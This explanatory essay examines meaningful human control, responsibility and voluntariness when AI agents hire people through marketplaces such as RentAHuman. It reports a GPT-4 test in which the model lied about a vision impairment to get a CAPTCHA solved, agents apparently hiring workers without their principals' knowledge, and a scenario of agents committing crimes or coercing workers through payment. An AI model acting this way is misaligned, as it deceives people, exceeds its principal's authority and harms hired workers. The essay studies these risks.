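# Meaningful Human Control over Tasks Directed by AI Agents

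## How AI agents hire people, and the three decisions at stake

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and can use tools. Most of these tools are digital, such as web browsers and code editors, but since early 2026 agents have also been able to hire people through marketplaces. The agent posts a paid task, chooses among the applicants and releases the money at the end. The best-known marketplace is RentAHuman, which the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and co-founder Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026.

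A person who takes such a task clicks a button to apply or accept, and in that sense agrees to it. But the click determines little about the task, because by then somebody else, or a program, has usually written the instructions, set the price and decided what counts as proof, and will later judge the result. How much the worker still controls bears on meaningful human control, the kind of control over a technical system that keeps people morally responsible for what the system does. Having a person carry out the task doesn't automatically provide that control.

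Software has long posted jobs for people. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and closed in 2026, let businesses send small tasks to online workers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Now a program may also decide which task to post. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 describes a 2023 test in which evaluators at the Alignment Research Center checked whether the model could get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

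In early December 2026, RentAHuman's home page advertised more than 787,000 profiles, which together listed over 100 countries. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a directory entry from July, put the number of profiles above 650,000, and Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, put it above 590,000 in March. These figures count registrations. Becher reported that Tani had confirmed more than 5,500 completed jobs, so even if every job had gone to a different person, fewer than one in a hundred registered workers would have done one by March. The December home page gives no count of completed jobs. Becher also counted 11,300 "active bounties" (the site's term for listings, which are public advertisements of paid tasks), but that figure probably counts places for workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found that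 the home page's bounty total in February matched the number of places on offer in just 303 listings.

### One hire from start to finish

RentAHuman publishes a guide to the software that connects agents to its site, and Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces it. The software uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents as an open standard for linking AI tools to outside data sources. In practice, MCP lets an agent find and call the functions that another service offers.

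Suppose someone tells an agent to get a parcel from the post office. The agent first needs an account. It can pair with a human operator, who types a short code into the website, or it can register itself with a name and an email address. The guide recommends self-registration as the fastest route because no human has to take part. The agent then searches the profiles by skill and maximum hourly rate. It can write to one person or post a listing for anyone to answer. The guide's sample listing is also for a parcel errand, and it gives the address, the parcel number, a requirement to carry valid ID, an estimate of one hour and a fixed price of $35.

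The platform notifies the agent each time a person applies. The agent reads the applications, accepts one and turns down the rest. On a standard account, somebody also has to put money into escrow, where the platform holds it until the requester or a rule releases it to the worker. Enterprise customers skip the deposit and pay once they have confirmed that the work is complete.

The worker goes to the post office and sends back proof, typically a photograph with a time stamp or location data. Either the human customer or the agent checks the proof. On its home page, RentAHuman tells the human customer to "confirm that the task was completed exactly as requested" before releasing the money, although the same page offers to let the customer's agent choose the worker. In Becher's description, the agent checks the photograph and triggers the payment.

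The guide describes some protection for the worker. When a requester commissions a particular person, the money goes out automatically if the requester does nothing. In the guide's example, a job due on 1 April pays on 3 April. If the requester opens a dispute, the money is frozen until a platform administrator has reviewed the case.

Other parts of the guide are less reassuring. One function creates a listing and assigns a person to it in a single step, and direct bookings start out as "confirmed" with no pending stage. The guide lists no point in either route at which the person agrees. Becher does describe workers choosing whether to accept the requests they receive, and nobody can force a worker to carry out a task. But a worker who cares about reviews may find it harder to withdraw from a booking that already counts as confirmed than to decline it beforehand.

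Other marketplaces use the same sequence. Glama, a directory of MCP software, lists a Russian service that lets an agent post a task, choose a worker, and approve the result, send it back for revision or reject it. Human Pages also lets agents create jobs, but only after they activate their account with a social-media post or a payment.

Four parties are involved when an AI agent hires a person. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The agent pursues the principal's goal, the platform runs the marketplace and holds the money, and the worker carries out the task. "Requester" is a looser word for whoever posted the listing, whether a person, an agent or a simple script. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) draws the arrangement as a pyramid with the worker at the bottom, and adds the developer of the AI model, who limits what the agent will do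 through safeguards and standing instructions. It is not obvious which of these parties the worker legally has a contract with.

### What the worker decides and what the requester controls

The worker decides whether to do the task, how to do it, and at what price. The requester has the power to set the task, select the worker, and release payment. Each of these powers affects all three of the worker's decisions, but to different degrees.

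| Requester's power | Whether to do the task | How to do it | At what price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | The description is most of what the worker has to go on | Instructions fix the place, time, method and proof | The listing carries a price and an estimate of hours |
| Selecting the worker | Willingness counts for nothing unless the requester accepts | The requester can favour applicants who promise to follow instructions | A search can leave out anyone above a maximum rate |
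| Releasing payment | Stopping halfway may mean no pay for time already spent | The standard for approval acts as a further instruction | The worker earns the price only if the money leaves escrow |

Setting the task probably matters most, because it determines what the worker knows. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see the task description but not the objective behind it. Someone hired to photograph a shopfront knows where to stand and which way to face, but may not know whether the picture is for a property survey or a burglary. A worker who can't tell has agreed to take the photograph without making any decision about its use.

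Payment comes last, but expectations about it affect how the worker does the task. A worker who expects a strict check of the proof will follow the instructions to the letter, even where departing from them would serve the principal better. For example, if the post office is closed and the parcel is waiting at a depot across town, a worker worried about payment is safer photographing the closed door than going to the depot.

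Workers have more say over price than the table suggests. They set their own hourly rates in their profiles, and the guide includes a messaging function for agreeing terms before a commission. This helps less when competition is strong, because a requester with dozens of applicants has little reason to haggle with any of them, and an agent can read through dozens of applications with almost no effort.

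None of these powers is unique to AI. A human client on a freelance site also writes the brief, picks the freelancer and approves the invoice, and software already does much of the assigning and evaluating on ride-hailing and delivery platforms. An AI agent makes it less clear who, if anyone, made the choices that affect the worker.

### Who decided to hire

News stories about "AI hiring humans" conflate at least three situations. In the first, a person decides on a task and uses software only to post it, such as a script that turns a spreadsheet into fifty listings. In the second, a person gives an agent instructions that include or clearly allow hiring someone, and the agent fills in the details. In the third, an agent pursuing a goal finds that it needs human help and hires someone, although nobody asked or expected it to.

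A listing from February 2026 shows how hard it is to tell them apart. The poster, in the text Krook reproduces, asks for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of Soho House Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Krook takes this as an agent speaking on behalf of its user. Mehta and Deshkumar describe what appears to be the same listing, posted from an agent account with the display name "Clawdia", and count it as suggestive evidence of agents acting in ways that their principals did not anticipate or approve. Krook's reading seems better, since David would presumably be at the door and would notice a stranger bringing a Pepsi. But the wording of the listing can't settle the question, and David may have written it himself as a joke.

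The best candidate for an agent that hired people on its own initiative is an account with the display name "Cursor Agent", after a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. It posted seven listings for software and design work. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that a coding assistant may have been hiring people to do parts of its job, possibly without the developer's knowledge, though they concede that a human could have been operating the account. Even if a coding assistant did post the listings, its initiative was only partial, because the developer would have chosen the goal and the assistant would have chosen to reach it by paying a person. Many real cases may be similar, with a principal setting the goal and leaving the means open.

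In Krook's first scenario, which has the same structure but a worse outcome, a user gives an agent a lawful objective, and the agent goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime, with hired people carrying out the physical parts. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers future agents that have no principal and would hire people to help themselves persist and grow. That is a forecast of what could happen if such agents joined a marketplace. The company's description of its business, on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, lists a more modest "AI-managed laundromat" among its live experiments. Somebody has presumably given an agent a standing job there that involves hiring, so the agent is acting on instructions, though very broad ones.

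The marketplace's records do not distinguish between these situations. RentAHuman logs whether a listing came through the website, the API or MCP, but as Mehta and Deshkumar explain, a person can use an API key by hand and a program can operate a browser. They also found listings arriving in rapid bursts, which is decent evidence that software posted the listings but much weaker evidence that software made the decisions, since a script working through a human's list would produce the same bursts. Workers had less information than the researchers did, because the site's data field labelled nearly every poster "human", including all those that came in through MCP.

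Requiring a person to pay is one practical check on an agent that starts hiring unprompted. On a standard RentAHuman account, the agent receives a link to a payment page, and according to the guide, the human operator pays for bookings of a worker's advertised services. That check disappears once the user has given the agent card details or logins, which Krook treats as the ordinary way to set an agent up for hiring. General-purpose agents vary in how they handle payment. Bhatt's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, which did a user's shopping but handed back control at the checkout. In Becher's account of RentAHuman, however, developers connect agents such as Claude or OpenClaw to the site, and the software pays workers from its own digital wallet. A principal can still set limits, and API Evangelist lists spending controls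 among RentAHuman's features, but a spending cap only limits the total loss and doesn't ensure that a person reviews each hire and its price.

### Asking the user or hiring a stranger

Agents also ask their own users for help, which is only superficially similar to hiring someone. An agent may need a missing detail, a password or permission for something irreversible. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call this escalation. MCP supports it by letting a service send the user a structured question, which the user may accept, reject or cancel. The main difficulty is the user's limited attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies one person working with several agents, whose questions all compete for that person's time. A question that an agent could have answered itself may delay one that only the person can answer.

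The user in that exchange owns the goal, so if the user says no, the work stops or changes direction. When a stranger turns down a listed job, the agent goes on to the next applicant. Zhu and Cai therefore treat paid hiring as a separate matter that involves the worker's consent, pay and identity, as well as disputes and the screening of prohibited tasks. They found no general protocol for recruiting people, paying them and checking their work across arbitrary tasks and institutions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also lists delegation from AI to humans as its own category and, drawing on ride-hailing and logistics, concludes that such delegation currently takes no account of human welfare.

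An agent may also ask for help from someone who is neither its user nor a hired stranger. Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI at the University of Cambridge, imagines an agent that needs its user's Social Security number while the user is in a meeting. The user's mother has the number and usually answers her phone, so the agent calls her. She did not set the agent's goal and is not paid for her help.

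Bhatt thinks the danger is that people become "less in the loop and more on call", and that pay has little to do with it. A clinician who signs off on a treatment plan exercises authority. Bhatt writes that when an agent prompts the same clinician only to check whether the patient has a fever, the clinician is working as a thermometer. The clinician is human, qualified and able to refuse in both cases, but has a say over the treatment only in the first.

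## What meaningful human control requires when a person carries out the task

Bhatt's clinician takes part in the treatment but has no say over it. Campaigners and diplomats faced the same problem in the 2010s, when they began to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own once launched. Keeping a human "in the loop" is an obvious safeguard but not enough, because a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is also in the loop, and it would be odd to say that this soldier chose the target.

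Article 36, a British campaign group that wanted more than a human presence, put "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate over autonomous weapons, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) dates the term to the group's 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. By 2014 the idea was a central theme of United Nations talks. The principle is that people rather than computers should stay in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars liked it, but policy-makers and engineers had no detailed account of what such control consists of.

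Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to give an account of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began with ordinary action, without machines, and asked when a person controls what they do in the sense that makes them responsible for it.

### Guidance control

They took their answer from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that responsibility for an action requires "guidance control" over it. On this theory, the process in the person that produces the action must respond to reasons, which means that, given a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it in a wide enough range of circumstances. The process must also be the person's own. It counts as their own if they see, on suitable evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that other people may react morally to them as a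 result.

Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help, agree that they ought to go out, and still be unable to go. Their decision-making fails to respond to a reason they accept. A coercive threat can have a similar effect. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. By contrast, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the outcome, because they chose that method and knew it was random.

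Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend Fischer and Ravizza's account to machines by treating an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. A person can then hand a decision to software and remain responsible for it, provided that the whole process, including the software, meets two conditions. The tracking condition adapts Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of responsiveness to reasons, and the tracing condition adapts their requirement of ownership.

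### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it is demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and machinery separate a person from the effects. "Responsive" has a technical sense here, taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed had the facts been different. For example, a weapon responsive to the presence of children near its target would register them if they were there and would not if they were not. Likewise, a system responsive to moral reasons would behave differently if the relevant people had different reasons.

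A system can get good results without tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies, and got new pictures right, by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and how its use may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of what the system does and their role in it.

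The same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for it, because these can easily fall to different people. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. No one then meets the whole tracing condition. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, in which the system causes harm but no one has the knowledge and control usually required for moral responsibility. Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist, although even they might want the right person to have control.

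Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands the weapon, so both conditions hold, and this is why the commander is culpable.

### Near and distant reasons, and four design properties

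The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons a system should track, or which of them. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges reasons on a scale from "proximal" to "distal", according to how closely they bear on what the system does. When a car steers right, the most proximal reason is the driver's intention to steer right. The intention to leave the motorway is more distal, followed by the plan to get home, and then the traffic laws and social norms that constrain everybody's plans.

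They use the scale to analyse a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car was responsive to the driver's near intentions, since it would have slowed if he had braked in time, but it did not respond to his more distant intention to arrive safely. A better design might have detected that he wasn't reacting to its warnings, slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane. Agents that hire people can fail in the same way. An agent might find a worker, agree a time and pay promptly, all as its principal would wish, but for an errand that the principal would be embarrassed to learn about.

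Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn the theory into four properties that engineers can design for:

- The system has an explicitly defined domain of morally loaded situations within which it ought to operate.
- The humans and AI agents in it have appropriate and mutually compatible representations, for example of the task and of one another.
- The responsibility that a human bears is commensurate with that human's ability and authority to control the system.
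- Explicit links connect the actions of the AI agents to the actions of humans who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Hiring a person through a marketplace strains all four, probably most of all the match between responsibility and authority. When that match fails, a person can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person is harmed and the technology's reputation is protected. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a carmaker that creates a moral crumple zone by having drivers accept terms and conditions that shift responsibility to them, even though it knows the limits of its driving software and of the people who will use it. Responsibility could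 shift to a worker in the same way when they click "accept".

### Two different questions about control

In nearly all these examples, the person directs and the machine executes. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) explicitly describes this arrangement as a relationship between controlling human agents and a controlled autonomous system. When an AI agent hires someone, part of that arrangement is reversed. A human principal may still have authority over the agent, but another person now carries out what the machine has decided.

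The theory has a place for this person, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count people among the elements of a system, along with vehicles, roads and laws. They want every element to respond to reasons as well as it can, and they have properly trained drivers in mind. A worker who photographs exactly what the listing describes would be an excellent element in this sense, because the worker's actions follow the principal's reasons exactly, but it doesn't follow that the worker controlled anything.

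Any hire raises the questions of whether some human controls the whole system, meaning the agent plus the worker, and whether the worker controls their own action. People easily confuse these two questions because in ordinary self-employment the person who does the job also makes most of the decisions about it.

A burglar might use an agent to hire people to photograph the back doors of houses. The burglar reads every listing before it goes out, understands what the agent can do, and would call off the operation if the plan changed. As with the unlawful commander, the system is under meaningful human control. The workers believe they are helping with a property survey, so they control the camera but not their part in the burglary.

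Suppose a developer leaves a coding assistant running overnight with a payment card on file, and the assistant decides that the project needs a logo and hires a designer. The designer gets a full brief, negotiates a higher price, chooses the method and can quit at any point, which is about as much control as any freelancer has. But no person decided to hire the designer, and the developer may have had no way of knowing that the assistant could hire anyone. If so, no human controls the system, even though the designer controls the work.

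These cases also show that the system may not be under meaningful human control even when a person carries out the task and the user has approved it. Both facts are often offered as reassurance, but the user's approval does not establish that the worker has meaningful control over their own part in the task.

### The shop photograph

A less extreme case shows how the two questions interact. An analyst at a firm that sells data on retail premises tells an agent to update the firm's file on a shopping street. The agent finds no recent picture of one shop, so it posts a listing offering $12 for four photographs with location data, including one taken through the window. A worker accepts and goes there the next morning. The owner comes out and objects because a member of staff is hiding from a violent former partner and the photographs might show her face.

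As for tracking, the analyst never had a near intention about this shop. Her distant reasons are to have an accurate file and, presumably, to avoid endangering anyone to get it. The owner neither designed nor deployed the system, so the owner's objection has to count through privacy law, ordinary norms about photographing people, or the analyst's own concern for others. All of these can be relevant moral reasons. Tracking then depends on the counterfactual test, which is whether the system would behave differently because the objection is a good one.

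Whether a shop owner's reason for refusing photographs affects what the system does depends on the terms of the job. Suppose the agent pays only for a complete set of pictures and checks only the location data and whether the shop is visible. It will then approve the photographs even if the owner had a good reason to refuse them. If the listing instead lets the worker report an objection and still collect the fee for the trip, the owner's reason changes what the worker does and, through the worker, what the system does.

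The worker is therefore the only part of the system that can take in what the owner says, so anything that stops the worker from acting on it also stops the system from tracking it. The two questions about control are logically separate, but in a case like this the system's responsiveness depends on the worker's freedom to respond. A decent worker might put the camera away and lose the $12. That would be the right outcome, but a system that depends on strangers giving up their pay is hardly "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive.

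Several parties could in principle stop the job. The worker can stop immediately, at their own expense. The owner has no way to contact the agent and can only try to persuade the worker. The analyst could cancel the job if she heard about the problem in time, but she may first learn of the shop from a complaint. The agent could withdraw the task if the worker wrote to it and it understood the message. The platform can freeze the payment, but the worker could still take a photograph.

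Tracing gives a messier result. The developers of the AI model know that it can use hiring tools, but they know nothing about this street and probably assume that whoever deploys the agent will supervise it. The worker knows that other people have moral reactions to what is happening, because the owner is shouting at them, but doesn't know what the agent is for or where the pictures will end up. If the analyst connected the agent to the marketplace herself and gave it a card, she was in a position to understand what it might do, and the outcome traces to her in the way that a coin toss traces to the person who chose to toss. If a colleague in another department set up the connection and she only typed a request, perhaps neither of them meets the condition. In either case, the owner is angry at the worker, which makes the worker a good candidate for a moral crumple zone.

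A worker may have a duty to ask questions before accepting a task, similar to one that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss for pilots, who should check before entering a cockpit that its systems will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips the check may bear responsibility for a later crash, even if they could no longer prevent it by then. But designers have an obligation not to make the check impossible or unduly difficult. A worker who failed to ask has a fairly good excuse on a marketplace where the listing omits the purpose and the requester may be a program.

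Pay also matters here. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall the case of Jim, in which a captain orders him to pick one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will die. Frances Kamm holds that responsibility traces to the captain, who created the choice. The photographer's dilemma is trivial by comparison but has a similar structure, because someone else set the terms under which respecting the owner's wishes costs the photographer $12.

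*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses an even closer case. Herbert, a human resources executive, turns down an applicant because accredited software recommended it. The software was biased, and Herbert had no way to see that. Kozlovski argues that Herbert isn't accountable for the discrimination, meaning that he doesn't deserve blame for it. He also isn't answerable for it, because he can't give the reasons behind it, and it isn't attributable to him, because it doesn't express his values. Herbert only passes on the system's verdict, and the photographer is in much the same position. When the owner asks "why my shop?", the photographer can only answer that the app offered $12. This changes once the owner explains about the member of staff. The photographer then has a reason to stop that nobody further up the chain has, and is accountable for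 continuing to shoot.

### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must track human reasons, but leave open whose. Later writers disagree about whose reasons count, which affects how much a worker's own reasons matter.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the literature had slipped into treating reasons as intentions and plans. He separates motivating reasons, the considerations on which someone acts, from normative reasons, the facts that count for or against an action. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes that it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Guidance control has to concern normative reasons. A person with an irresistible addiction has plenty of motivation but isn't in control, because they can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. Veluwenkamp concludes that if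 tracking derives from guidance control, it should concern normative reasons as well.

On this reading, the danger to the member of staff counts against the photograph even if the analyst never thought of it. Hazards to the worker count in the same way. An icy road is a reason not to send someone on an errand, even if they are keen to go. A system that tracked only its principal's intentions would take the ice into account only if the principal cared about it.

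But Veluwenkamp also finds a problem with using tracking to help determine who is responsible. Defenders of the theory want to use tracking this way because they think the person whose reasons a system tracks controls it. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, treat all normative reasons as agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else in the same circumstances. If those theories are right, no reasons belong to the operator rather than the designer, so tracking can't identify who is responsible.

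He sees three possible solutions. One is to deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would mean rejecting a widely held family of moral theories. Another is to return to motivating reasons, which would mean losing the support of theories of individual responsibility. The third, which he prefers, is to let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible and use the tracking condition only to specify which reasons and facts the system should respond to.

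Veluwenkamp doesn't discuss hired workers, but his preferred solution suits them well. It allows the worker's reasons to shape what an agent does without making the worker responsible for the agent. Under the older view, which he quotes from a paper on truck platooning, drivers are fully responsible to the extent that the vehicle responds to their intentions. If that principle applied to hired errands, a marketplace that responded more to its workers' wishes would make them more responsible for what went wrong.

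Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply to Veluwenkamp that reasons are tied to roles. A research-group leader has a reason to protect her students' time because she is their supervisor, which makes the reason hers even if anybody could share its ultimate basis. The reply restores the link between tracking and responsibility, but only where there is a principal with a definite role. It also makes other people's interests count through that role, so a worker's safety would count because people who commission work have duties to those who do it. This seems right but incomplete, because a principal who doesn't know that their agent has hired anyone is unlikely to realise that they have this role.

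Kozlovski raises a different doubt, that normative reasons alone sometimes lead to the wrong answer. A self-driving car that refused to take a gambling addict to a casino would be tracking good reasons but might still be overstepping. The same concern applies to agents meant to look after workers. An agent that turned down an applicant because the errand was a poor use of their afternoon would be responding to a real reason, but it would also be taking the decision away from the worker.

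Kozlovski's main point is that reasons often don't settle a choice, a problem he calls reasons underdetermination. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't equally good either. In such choices, a small improvement to one option often doesn't make it better than the other, so tossing a coin seems the wrong response. He argues that neither Veluwenkamp's proposal nor the scale of near and distant reasons solves this problem, because a system could identify every relevant reason and still have no basis for picking one course of action.

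Underdetermination, where the reasons don't settle a choice, can arise at two points in a hired task. The agent may have to weigh the value of a complete file against annoying the owner, and if the reasons don't settle it, the choice will be arbitrary unless a person makes it. The worker may have to weigh earning $12 against keeping a morning free. Kozlovski reports Ruth Chang's view that in such cases a person can create a reason for one option by committing to it, and that this is how people come to govern their own lives. If Chang is right, there is a case for leaving the decision with the worker even if the agent is the better judge, because perfect weighing would still leave some choices open.

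### Recent work on overseeing agents

As agents became more capable, the debate moved from single decisions to long sequences of them. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. Each refusal of a meeting is easy to justify, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. Checking every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and reviewing the totals afterwards may come too late.

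They propose that the principal set out a "normative agenda" beforehand. It states the purposes of the delegation, the limits on what the agent may do, what the agent should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back. The principal later inspects what happened and revises the agenda. If something goes wrong, the principal must answer for the agenda, whether or not they were at fault. Baum and colleagues distinguish answering, which means giving reasons, from deserving blame.

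For the shop photograph, an agenda might allow the agent to hire people for outdoor photographs only, and require it to ask the analyst if anyone objects. That would give the analyst far more control over the system, but it would help the worker only if the worker knew about the rule and could use it. Baum and colleagues want people affected by an agent to be able to challenge what it does, and they recognise that this takes institutional standing and resources as well as readable records. A hired worker would be an obvious candidate for that standing, but Baum and colleagues' main example is about a principal and her correspondents.

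Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are less hopeful about the person supervising the agent. They review evidence that supervising automated systems weakens the attention and skill it requires. Users who have to approve one step after another stop checking each step closely. If that carries over to hiring, an analyst who approves thirty listings in a morning can't be relied on to notice the one that sends somebody to photograph through a window. The log would still show her approval, making it look as though she had exercised control.

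Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) give workers more prominence in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, a white paper from a workshop on the future of work. They hold that people have meaningful control over an AI-assisted workflow if they keep the competence, time, information and authority to detect errors, challenge assumptions and override decisions. They also want assessors to treat control as something workers "can actually exercise", beyond a formal role. They note that in Singapore, 74% of young workers with degrees used new technology at work, compared with 38% of those with secondary qualifications. The same formal role may therefore give different people very different amounts of control.

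Wu and colleagues write about workers who review what agents produce. In Mitchell and colleagues' account, the overseer is the agent's user, and Baum and colleagues build their theory around the principal. None of these works focuses on the worker whom an agent hires, but some of their tests still apply to that worker. By Wu and colleagues' standard, the photographer outside the shop has the competence to see that something is wrong and perhaps the time to deal with it, but lacks information about the task's purpose and the authority to change the task.

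### Whether "control" is the right word

A sceptic might reply that none of this is about control, because everyone who works for somebody else follows instructions. Couriers don't know what is in the parcels they carry, and decorators paint walls in colours they dislike, yet nobody says they have lost control of their actions. If workers on agent marketplaces are worse off, the sceptic continues, it is because they have too little information or bargaining power, and those problems already have names. Borrowing a term from the weapons debate might even mislead, by suggesting that a person is a kind of device. Battaglia warns against a similar confusion over the word "autonomy", which can mean either a condition of moral agency or a system's ability to do things unaided.

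The objection has some force against using "meaningful human control" for the worker's situation, because that phrase names a relation between people and a technical system. It has less force against the word "control" itself, because guidance control was a theory about people and their own actions before anyone applied it to weapons. Guidance control also describes the problem more precisely than "too little information" does. A missing fact reduces a worker's control when it would have been a strong reason to act differently, and a payment rule reduces that control when it makes acting on such a reason too costly. For example, a courier's ignorance of what is in a parcel matters if it contains a weapon but not if it contains books.

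The sceptic is also right that most workers control something. The photographer knows they are taking a picture and can lower the camera. But one action can have many true descriptions. The same movement may be pressing a button, photographing a shop, and revealing where a frightened woman works. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this the "accordion effect", a term that Joel Feinberg coined and Donald Davidson took up. The photographer controls the action under the first two descriptions, but not under the third until the owner speaks. It is therefore more accurate to ask which descriptions of the task the worker could have known and acted on than simply whether the worker had control.

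Guidance control is not a theory of fair prices, so its vocabulary fits questions about pay less well. A worker could know everything about the errand, be free to stop at any time, and still accept $12 because the rent is due on Friday. That worker has guidance control, because their decision-making responds to reasons and is their own. If something is wrong with the bargain, the problem is whether the worker accepted voluntarily, whether the requester exploited their need, or how much power the requester held over them.

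## When accepting a task is a free choice

Suppose an AI agent sends the same offer to two people, Ruth and Owen, and both accept. The agent will pay $25 for taking a sealed envelope to an office across town by noon. To prove delivery, they must film the receptionist accepting it. The money is already in escrow. The offer expires after ten minutes, and the agent ignores counter-offers. Ruth earns a salary from a part-time library job and has the day off. Owen lost his job last month and has spent his savings. He has no money for food this evening and no other offer of work.

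Ruth and Owen both understand the terms and respond to reasons, so both have guidance control over the decision. Yet Owen's acceptance seems less free than Ruth's. Philosophers have tried to explain such differences, or to show that they are only apparent, in terms of coercion, voluntariness, exploitation and domination.

### Threats and offers

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" still frames the debate. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, one person coerces another by credibly announcing a consequence that will make some action less attractive, and the other person refrains from the action partly to avoid that consequence. Normally only threats coerce. But an offer such as "$25 if you deliver the envelope, nothing if you don't" is as conditional as the threat "your money or your life", so Nozick needed a way to tell offers from threats.

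He compared each proposal with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. A mugger is making a threat because anyone who refuses him gets hurt, whereas people can normally keep their wallets without getting hurt. If Owen refuses the errand, he is no worse off than he was before the agent proposed it, so the agent has made him an offer. By this test, it has coerced neither him nor Ruth.

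"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day, then proposes to skip a beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer if the baseline is the slave's usual day, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to be treated. Alan Wertheimer later built his theory on the moral baseline, holding that a proposal is coercive if refusing would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, typically through a violation of their rights, and they have no reasonable choice but to give in.

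The moral baseline matters more once the work has begun. Suppose Owen delivers the envelope, and the agent then tells him to wait an hour for a reply and carry it back, or it will reject his video. He has already earned the $25, so this is a threat even if the agent words it politely. Ruth can refuse and open a dispute, while Owen needs to eat tonight and may have no reasonable choice but to comply. A hire that begins with an offer can turn into coercion because the requester still controls the payment.

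Some philosophers think that offers can coerce too. *Coercive wage offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) challenges Nozick's view that employers who act within their rights can't coerce anyone. In Zimmerman's best-known case, a destitute person is on an island where the only prospective employer pays a pittance and also stops anyone from building boats. Without that interference the person could leave and do better, so Zimmerman counts the job offer as coercive. The agent has done nothing to keep Owen from other work, though a marketplace that barred its workers from rival sites would come closer to the island case.

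Joel Feinberg thought an offer could be coercive even if the person making it hadn't caused the predicament. Kiener's *Coercion* recounts Feinberg's example of a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. Feinberg's view fits that case well, but it also implies that a very tempting offer is coercive merely because it is tempting. Calling the envelope errand coercive seems a stretch, since withdrawing the offer wouldn't feed Owen.

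### Having an acceptable alternative

Serena Olsaretti's account locates the problem in Owen's choice without accusing anyone of causing it. Olsaretti (2004), in *Liberty, Desert and the Market*, argues that freedom isn't enough for voluntariness and that people make non-voluntary choices even when nobody coerces them. In her later wording, a choice is non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because they believe that all the alternatives are unacceptable. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, explains what each part of this definition involves:

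- The standard of acceptability is objective, and going without food, water or shelter falls below it. Ruth may feel that she can't bear to miss a concert that the $25 would pay for, but she still accepts voluntarily.
- The belief can be false. If a food bank round the corner would feed Owen tonight and he has never heard of it, his choice is still non-voluntary.
- The lack of alternatives has to be the reason for the choice. If Owen loves cycling across town and would have taken the job with a full fridge, he accepts voluntarily despite his poverty.

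Because of the last condition, nobody can read voluntariness off a marketplace's records. Even Owen's bank balance wouldn't settle the matter.

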